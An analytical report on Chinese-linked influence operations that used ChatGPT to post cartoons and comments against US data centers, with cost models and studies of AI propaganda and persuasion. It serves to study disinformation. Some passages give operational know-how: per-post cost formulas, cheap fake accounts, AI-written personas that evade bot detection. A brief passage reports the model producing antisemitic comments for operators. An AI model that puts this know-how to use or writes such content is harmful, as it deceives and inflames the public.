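The link to China is weaker than the link to Maryland. The institute did not find that Singham funds the PSL, which was founded in 2004, before he began funding his network. A former associate of his says the PSL controls two of the network's organizations, which would reverse the supposed direction of control.

Lyman testified that these campaigns contributed to ten moratoriums, one permanent ban, four rejected or abandoned projects, and delays or reductions to about $23.6 billion in investment. The dollar figure covers projects in places where the PSL took part, but does not show how much investment would have gone ahead without the party. It includes Tucson's $3.6 billion Project Blue, which is now proceeding on county land after the city rejected it. In DeForest, Wisconsin, a residents' group led the campaign and the PSL supported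 it. Heatmap's research service counts more than 530 counties and municipalities that have restricted or banned data centers, so even if the PSL had caused all eleven moratoriums and bans, they would be about 2% of the total.

Larger estimates of blocked projects also show how strong the opposition is without showing who caused it. House Republicans cited a report that put the value of delayed or obstructed projects in Virginia alone at $45.8 billion, according to Axios. Adding such estimates together could count some projects twice.

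The evidence on foreign donors and state media is thinner. The institute wrote of more than $2 billion in foreign-tied money for American advocacy groups. Masley traced it to European donors who had supported climate and other progressive causes, mostly over ten years, before some of the recipients turned against data centers. He also cites the security firm Alethea, which counted about 700 mentions of data centers in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media in the first half of 2026, a small fraction of their coverage of AI. The Chinese articles were mostly open propaganda, much of it apparently for domestic readers. Whatever its motives, coverage that state media publish under their own names is not a covert influence operation.

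None of this is evidence about the two banned clusters. Lyman's testimony treated X's bot farm and Singham's nonprofits as parts of one campaign, but OpenAI traced the data center cartoons to a probable contractor for provincial clients and reported no connection with Singham, the PSL or state broadcasters. The signatures in Maryland are not evidence that anyone read the cartoons. A skeptic who cites Linvill's 90 posts against the whole case makes a similar mistake, because the cartoons' failure on X does not show that the petition failed.

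Both sides agree that the opposition is at least partly genuine. According to Masley, the institute's second report repeatedly calls it "real and mostly homegrown", and Lyman told Congress that Americans have "genuine concerns" that deserve a hearing. The two sides still disagree about how much Chinese-aligned groups added to the opposition.

### The replies

Linvill saw no need for China to pay anyone. He told NPR that the people talking about data centers were "real people with real passions". According to Masley, Linvill has also argued that if the Chinese government were serious about covertly shaping this debate, it would probably not run its operation on OpenAI's own product.

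Graphika, which had followed the opposition on Facebook, Bluesky, TikTok and other platforms for a year, reached a similar view. Its analyst Dina Sadek told WIRED that domestic actors led the online conversation. She named two possible exceptions: a network of AI-generated avatars that occasionally mentioned American technology companies, and Facebook pages, often with administrators in Bangladesh, that may have posted images opposing data centers for money. Her finding covers online activity and can't be used to determine who funds a nonprofit.

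Masley argues that American sources explain the opposition well enough. He can usually trace a popular claim to an American newspaper, and he links the spread of the complaint about AI's water use to articles in Bloomberg and the New York Times in May 2025. He found that two of the 231 organizations behind a December 2025 letter demanding a national moratorium had loose ties to Singham's circle. Masley thinks much of the opposition rests on bad reporting, so he has no obvious reason to flatter it, which makes his argument that it began in America more persuasive.

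Ben Green, who studies information at the University of Michigan, argued in *From the Trump administration to Kevin O'Leary, there's a new narrative* (Rogelberg, 2026) that if China could change American opinion this much, it would use that power on other issues too. This argument is weaker because a government can help a movement that it could never have started.

The two Utah groups that Kevin O'Leary accused of working for China denied it. "We are certainly not a Chinese cell," said Gabi Finlayson of the consultancy Elevate Strategies. A secretly funded group would also deny it, but NPR checked the tax documents of the other group, Alliance for a Better Utah, and found revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. O'Leary had alleged millions. On 25 June he said he had "no evidence" of Chinese funding for either group or the people he had named. Several groups in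 the Bitcoin Policy Institute's report have also denied Chinese funding or involvement.

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, froze data center construction in August 2026. In a Fox News interview, he credited his constituents and granted that China was trying to influence the debate, but said of his own decision, "None of that has anything to do with China," according to TNW. Demand for power in Texas was also five times what the state could supply. Any governor would rather credit voters than foreign propaganda, but Abbott could have used the China theory as an excuse to let construction continue. He instead adopted rules that he says have stopped about 1,800 projects.

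## How AI changed the operators' output and costs

The posts almost certainly did not move American opinion, but AI may have made them much cheaper to produce. OpenAI could read the operators' requests, so there is good evidence of what the operators used ChatGPT for, but it is harder to establish how much time or money it saved them.

### What the operators asked for

Both teams used ChatGPT for office work as well as for propaganda.

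| Task | Data Center Bandwagon | Tech and Tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Short comments | On electricity demand and household bills | In bulk, to a set number and length, in a colloquial tone |
| Pictures | Comic strips, and text added to existing images | Cartoons of President Trump |
| Longer writing | Messages to a YouTuber | Articles that favored China |
| Languages | English and Chinese | English, Chinese, Italian and Japanese |
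| Routine computing | Code for managing accounts; tidying lists of usernames and links | Help with designing a system to monitor social media |
| Internal documents | Writing and polishing work reports | Editing work reports |

The savings probably varied a lot by task. Someone with good English can write a short comment about electricity bills in a few minutes, so ChatGPT saved at most a few minutes per comment. Without it, a team with no illustrator would have had to hire one or give up on comic strips, and a team with no one who could write Italian or Japanese would have had to hire someone or give up on those languages.

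ChatGPT also improved the operators' English. Stilted phrasing and badly translated idioms have often exposed foreign operations, but the title of one comic strip used "foot the bill" as an American would. The team still lacked an American's judgment. It attached #datacentersuccess to complaints about data centers, though OpenAI did not report whether a person or ChatGPT chose the hashtag.

The work reports are easy to overlook because they were not meant for Americans. A contractor has to account for its time, and a well-written report can make a failing campaign look respectable to the client. If ChatGPT saved the team an afternoon of report writing each week, it lowered the cost of the contract without increasing the number of posts.

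### What ChatGPT refused

OpenAI described one case in which ChatGPT clearly refused a request, for personal attacks on Teacher Li, and another in which it gave a partial answer. In the second case, a user in the Tech and Tariffs cluster asked for the concept of a system that would automatically collect "harmful" information from "key persons" on social media, analyze their videos and send out warnings. ChatGPT produced about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it for surveillance.

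OpenAI did not report that its models refused to write any of the data center material. This is unsurprising, because blaming data centers for higher bills is a legitimate opinion, and a homeowner in Maryland might ask for help writing the same comment. The deception lay in who would post it. A model can't detect this from the wording of a request alone, but investigators may detect it from the account's other requests and work reports. OpenAI's main remedy was therefore to ban the accounts.

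The Chinese-language comments with antisemitic tropes are harder to explain. OpenAI reported that the operators obtained such comments from the model, but the company did not publish the requests or say why the model had complied.

### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI did not publish how much the operators produced or what it cost, and it did not compare their output with what the same teams had produced before they had AI. Nobody outside the company can therefore calculate how much ChatGPT raised their output, and OpenAI may not be able to either, since it cannot see the work they did without ChatGPT.

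The published details don't show how much AI changed the operators' output. The user who requested a large batch of comments may not have used them all, and Linvill's count of 90 posts covers only one hashtag. The only way to judge the likely size of the change is to look at operations that researchers have measured.

### A Russian site before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DC Weekly, a fake American news site run by a Russian influence operation. The campaign adopted AI partway through, so the researchers could compare it before and after. Linvill, one of the four researchers, later looked into the data center posts.

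Until September 2023, the site's operators copied stories almost word for word, mostly from the hyperpartisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the original outlet's name with their own. Around 20 September, they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the copied wording disappeared and the model's notes to its users sometimes appeared in the published articles. One article included a note about its cynical tone toward the US government and NATO.

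Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during its earlier, busier period. The operators had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so comparing with those months would have exaggerated the gain. The researchers could not rule out that something else had changed at the same time, such as the number of staff, and they did not know what the site cost to run.

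To measure the breadth of the coverage, Wack and colleagues used a program that groups words into topics and estimates how much of each article belongs to each topic. They then calculated each article's entropy, which is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as the article spreads across more of them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This average measures how much a typical article mixes topics, so a site that published on 28 topics, one per article, would score zero. Wack and colleagues, however, took the rise as a sign that the site covered more subjects.

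Their evidence about sources better supports the claim of greater breadth. Before the switch, the operators depended on a few outlets that already had the slant they wanted. Afterward, they could take a story from a mainstream outlet and have the model add the slant. Articles about guns and crime also became more common, even after the researchers controlled for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel, though this may have been an unintended result of the new method.

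To test persuasiveness, the researchers chose 20 articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period, and showed them to 880 American adults. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

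This test held AI to a high standard, because other outlets' writers had produced the older articles. Without ChatGPT, the data center team would presumably have relied on its own English or a paid translator, so AI may have improved its posts more than it improved DC Weekly's articles. The comparison is weaker for quantity. Rewriting a news story is a different job from writing a two-line comment, so the figure of 2.4 should not be applied to the posts on X.

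### Musser's estimate of the savings

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) was the first serious attempt to estimate the cost of AI propaganda, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It used press reports about Russian troll operations to estimate that workers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour. On average, a human-written post cost about $0.44, while the fee for generating a post of similar length with a language model was about $0.01.

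Musser assumed that a person would still check every draft. The cost of a usable post then depends on the hourly wage *w*, the number of posts *L* that a person can write in an hour, the factor *a* by which checking is faster than writing, and the share *p* of drafts that are good enough to use:

cost per usable post = (*w* / (*a* × *L*) + model fee) / *p*

If checking a draft is five times as fast as writing one, the labor per draft falls from $0.44 to about $0.09, and the fee brings the cost to $0.10. If three in four drafts are usable, each usable draft costs $0.10 / 0.75, or $0.13, a saving of about 70%.

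Because the fee is so small, AI saves money roughly whenever *a* is greater than 1/*p*. If one draft in four is usable, checking must be more than four times as fast as writing for AI to save money. Musser's break-even point, averaged over a wide range of assumptions, was also about one usable draft in four. With three in four usable, a campaign of 10 million posts would save about $3 million, with a 95% interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

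The interval is that wide because Musser had little data. The wages came from a handful of Russian job advertisements and news reports, and the estimates of *a* came from studies of programmers. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so a low share of usable drafts is probably no longer much of a problem for short posts.

More important for the data center case, Musser counted only the cost of making content. He noted that maintaining many fake accounts often costs more than writing content for them.

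### The cost of a post

A simple formula can include the accounts:

cost per post = labor + model fees + (cost of an account / posts it makes before suspension)

The figures below are invented to show how the formula works. They are not estimates of what either Chinese team paid.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labor at $6 an hour | 10 minutes: $1.00 | 2 minutes: $0.20 |
| Model fees | None | Negligible |
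| A $0.50 account that lasts two posts | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Total per post | $1.25 | $0.45 |

In this example, AI cuts the labor cost by 80% but the total by only 64%, because the price of the account stays the same. The account's share of the cost rises from a fifth to more than half. Speeding up drafting further would save little, since a post would still cost $0.25 even if drafting took no time. If the account instead survived for 50 posts, its cost per post would drop to one cent and the total to $0.21.

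This matters in practice because of the suspensions on X. The accounts that Linvill traced posted only two or three times each, so their operators had to spread the cost of each account over very few posts. At the invented prices, all 90 posts with #capacityauction would have cost $112.50 without AI and $40.50 with it. Saving $72 would not matter to a company with provincial governments as clients. AI would save substantial amounts only over many thousands of posts, or on work such as cartoons, which take much longer than ten minutes to make by hand.

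Real prices for accounts are low. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what sellers charge to pass the text-message check required for a new account. In the year to July 2025, the average for X was about $0.10. The full cost of an account is higher, since somebody must also set it up, and some purchases fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts through one large provider, only 21% of attempts worked. The invented $0.50 is therefore not unreasonable, but no source confirms it for these operators.

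An operator who wants an audience should care less about the cost of a post than about the cost of a reaction from a real person:

cost per authentic engagement = total cost / number of authentic engagements

For the 59 accounts with no engagement, the denominator is zero, so the result is undefined whether a post costs $1.25 or $0.45. AI therefore can't have made those posts more cost-effective by this measure. Counting all engagement would hide the problem, because reactions can also be bought. According to the Cambridge researchers, a 2022 study found that about ten euros bought 200 fake comments. At that price, the team could have reported a cost of five cents per comment to its client without having reached anyone.

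### The cost of changing a mind

Most experiments on AI persuasion pay participants to engage with a message, so they don't measure whether people would otherwise receive it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) studied both whether people receive a message and whether it persuades them. In two experiments with 10,417 participants, a conversation with Anthropic's Claude was about as persuasive as a campaign video. In the first experiment, both raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained after five weeks.

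The researchers then tried to find people who would talk to the chatbot outside an experiment. They spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, with about $0.05 going to the model and the rest to advertising.

Chen and colleagues concluded that persuading a voter cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary advertising. The comparison depends heavily on their assumption that a chatbot would be as persuasive in the real world as in the experiment, while a video would keep only 1% of its effect, the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted. The median guess, 14%, would lower the cost of advertising to about $7 per voter, well below that of a chatbot. The split between model fees and recruitment does not depend on these guesses and is more useful for judging an operation that had good text but no readers.

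Newer models are more persuasive, so the older finding that AI only matched campaign advertising is out of date. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants, run in the second half of 2025. On a question about tuition, chatbots from four companies raised support by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video on the same question.

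The participants in that comparison had a conversation in which the chatbot typically wrote about 600 words and could answer their objections. The researchers measured opinions immediately afterward. Someone who sees a cartoon under a hashtag looks at it for a second or two and gets no such answers. The results are therefore a better guide to what a team could achieve with private messages than with the posts that Linvill found.

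*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, August 2026) simulated a complete campaign, from planning to changes in attitude. AI agents played both the operators and the ordinary users of a social network. The main runs had 10,000 users and 1,000 operators, and the largest had ten times as many of each. The researchers compared every main run with a matching one that had no operators, and repeated each comparison 13 times.

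On a scale from 0 to 10, the simulated campaigns raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points each. A separate campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points. These numbers depend on rules the researchers wrote. An AI judge rated each post a user saw, and a formula converted the rating into a change of attitude, adjusting for how much the user trusted the source and how often they had already seen the post. Olejnik and colleagues state that the results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

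The simulation is more useful for its separate records of publication, exposure and changes in attitude. In the main runs, about half of the users interacted with an operator's account, partly because one account in eleven belonged to an operator. The data center team had nothing like that presence on X. Even if the simulated changes in attitude were realistic, they would describe a campaign that had already reached an audience, which this one failed to do.

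### Distribution as the limit

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* that AI would make propaganda cheaper, better written and easier to produce in bulk. They also listed what a propagandist would need: a capable model, access to it, a means of distributing the text and an audience open to the message. ChatGPT gave the data center team a capable model and access to it.

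The team's accounts had cartoons but no readers, so a shortage of cartoons was not what limited their reach. Posting ten times as many from accounts that were just as short-lived would probably have attracted hardly any more readers.

A group of commercial spammers did much better with similar tools and the same subject. The technology news site 404 Media found hundreds of Facebook pages, with names such as "Life in Texas" and "History of Wisconsin", that posted AI-generated images against data centers. A common image showed farmland mowed to spell out a refusal to give up an inch to a data center, with the scenery adapted to each state. Many of the images had thousands of likes and hundreds of shares.

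The pages were poor quality. One for fans of Alabama's football team told the story of a mother and daughter who had turned down $26 million for their farm. The story was mostly true, but a reader pointed out that it had happened in Kentucky. On another page, someone commented that, according to Facebook, every farmer in every state had mowed the same message. People clicked anyway, so poor pictures are unlikely to be why the Chinese team failed.

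The spammers had pages that people already followed for state pride or football, and Facebook's recommendation system could show popular images to others. When data centers became a profitable subject, the spammers could add them to their usual posts. The Chinese team, by contrast, started with the subject and posted about it from accounts that nobody followed. 404 Media could not establish who ran the spam pages, but whoever ran them apparently wanted money from advertisements and links, and so had a strong reason to build an audience first.

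This is not a controlled comparison. Facebook is a different platform from X, and some of the likes may have been inauthentic. The results also varied, and the Alabama post had only 56 likes and 5 shares when 404 Media saw it. The messages differed too, since a threatened family farm is a more stirring subject than a capacity auction, and the comic strips might have bored even a large audience. The Fish Food tweets are better evidence that the account matters, because their views varied widely from one account to another.

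Before generative AI, Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week at its height with a staff of 400, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is two or three items per employee per week, which anyone with ChatGPT could now produce in minutes. Despite that low output per employee, the agency's material reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook through 470 pages, accounts and groups.

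The most successful operation OpenAI has exposed barely used AI for its content. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian group that ran a fake research center in Latin America. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five on the Breakout Scale, the first it had rated that high, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. Much of what the center published was original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

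Influence operations don't need their own followers to spread AI-written text if they can place it in outlets that already have readers. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that a Chinese actor had used ChatGPT to write long Spanish articles attacking the United States, and that mainstream Latin American news outlets had published them. An Iranian operation described in the October 2026 report placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists.

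In *Cheap Tricks*, Graphika analysts Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed a series of operations that had adopted AI, several of them Chinese. They found that operators usually produced more content faster, but the quality was low and few real people responded. Sadek said in *Some of the largest online propaganda campaigns are using 'AI slop'* that the vast majority of such posts had also received little or no attention before AI.

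The reach of one of Sadek and Fulde-Hardy's cases, Shadow Play, is less clear. This network of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels with AI voiceovers had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy discounted these figures because the videos drew few comments, and those mostly looked inauthentic. Bots may have generated the views, but people also often watch videos without commenting. If even a tenth of the views were real, these cheaply produced videos reached a considerable audience on a platform that recommends videos to people who don't already follow the channel.

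The cases are strong evidence that poor distribution limited the influence of the data center posts, but they can't establish that it was the only limit. The cartoons didn't reach enough people to show whether Americans would have found them convincing.

### More attempts and better personas

Cheap production could still help an operation find readers, because it can afford to fail more often. At the invented prices above, $1,000 pays for 800 posts without AI and about 2,200 with it. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that each post has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being picked up by someone with a large following. The chance that this happens at least once is

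1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*

for *n* posts, or about 8% for 800 posts and 20% for 2,200. Operators who can afford to wait for one lucky hit would find this a real improvement.

The calculation assumes that each post has an independent chance of success. But when X suspends a batch of new accounts within days, their posts all fail for the same reason, and if each post's chance is practically zero, posting more achieves nothing. More posts would help this team only if it also varied where and how it posted. The team seems to have understood this, since its Facebook plan included tests of different topics and audiences.

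AI may be more valuable for making accounts believable. A convincing persona needs months of ordinary posts about food, work and the news, and without AI, operators have to pay someone to write them. A model can write them for almost nothing. In the formula, this would lower the cost of each post and might also lengthen the life of the account. Most of the remaining savings come from longer account life.

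DC Weekly is the best evidence that an operation can benefit from AI text that hardly anyone reads. Wack and colleagues thought that the site's thousands of rewritten articles served mainly to make it look like a real newspaper. The operators placed a small number of invented stories among them. Tens of thousands of social media accounts and members of Congress repeated one of these stories, a false report that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. The wider Russian network also pushed the invented stories through other outlets and social media, so it is impossible to tell how much the rewritten articles contributed to their success.

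Other operators seem to be moving in this direction. Pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X roughly halved their number of posts between 2024 and 2026 while using more images and languages, according to VPNCentral's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online*, which summarized research by Two Six Technologies. The company's *More sophistication, less slop* attributes the change partly to operators trying to evade the platforms' bot detection. Two Six Technologies identified the accounts with its own machine-learning models and did not attribute them to particular operators, so the trend may partly reflect which accounts its models can recognize. Still, the drop in volume suggests that operators don't value AI only for producing more posts.

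The January accounts belong to the older style. They are good evidence that low-effort posts from disposable accounts fail, but they don't help much in judging what the same team could do with accounts that lasted a year. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes measuring the "uplift" AI gives an operation, meaning the improvement over what its operators could have done without it. Nobody has yet published a before-and-after comparison for patient work inside communities that is as good as the one for DC Weekly.

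### The choice of an American model

Both teams used an American company's product to attack American technology policy, although China has capable models of its own. OpenAI called this ironic and wrote that it was "not in a position to determine what drove this choice". The choice is odder given the Chinese program of "cyber special operations" that OpenAI had described in February. That program emphasized running Chinese models on the operators' own computers, where no foreign company could monitor their use.

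The operators may have chosen ChatGPT because it was better at English or cartoons, or because their staff were used to it. Musser suggested in 2023 that propagandists might prefer whatever is easiest to start using, even when another choice would be cheaper in the long run. A contractor might also care less about secrecy than its client does. No published evidence favors any of these explanations.

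The teams may not have relied on ChatGPT alone. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that operators move easily between models, citing an operation Anthropic had exposed that year, run by an actor whose ChatGPT accounts OpenAI had banned the year before. This limits what a ban can achieve. In Musser's model, a propagandist who loses access to a monitored service switches to a freely downloadable AI model that is nearly as good, so monitoring adds little to the operation's costs.

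OpenAI also had limited knowledge of the operators' output. For example, the posts about stolen ChatGPT data apparently did not come from OpenAI's models. People or another company's model may have written them, so even a full count of the operators' ChatGPT output would leave them out.
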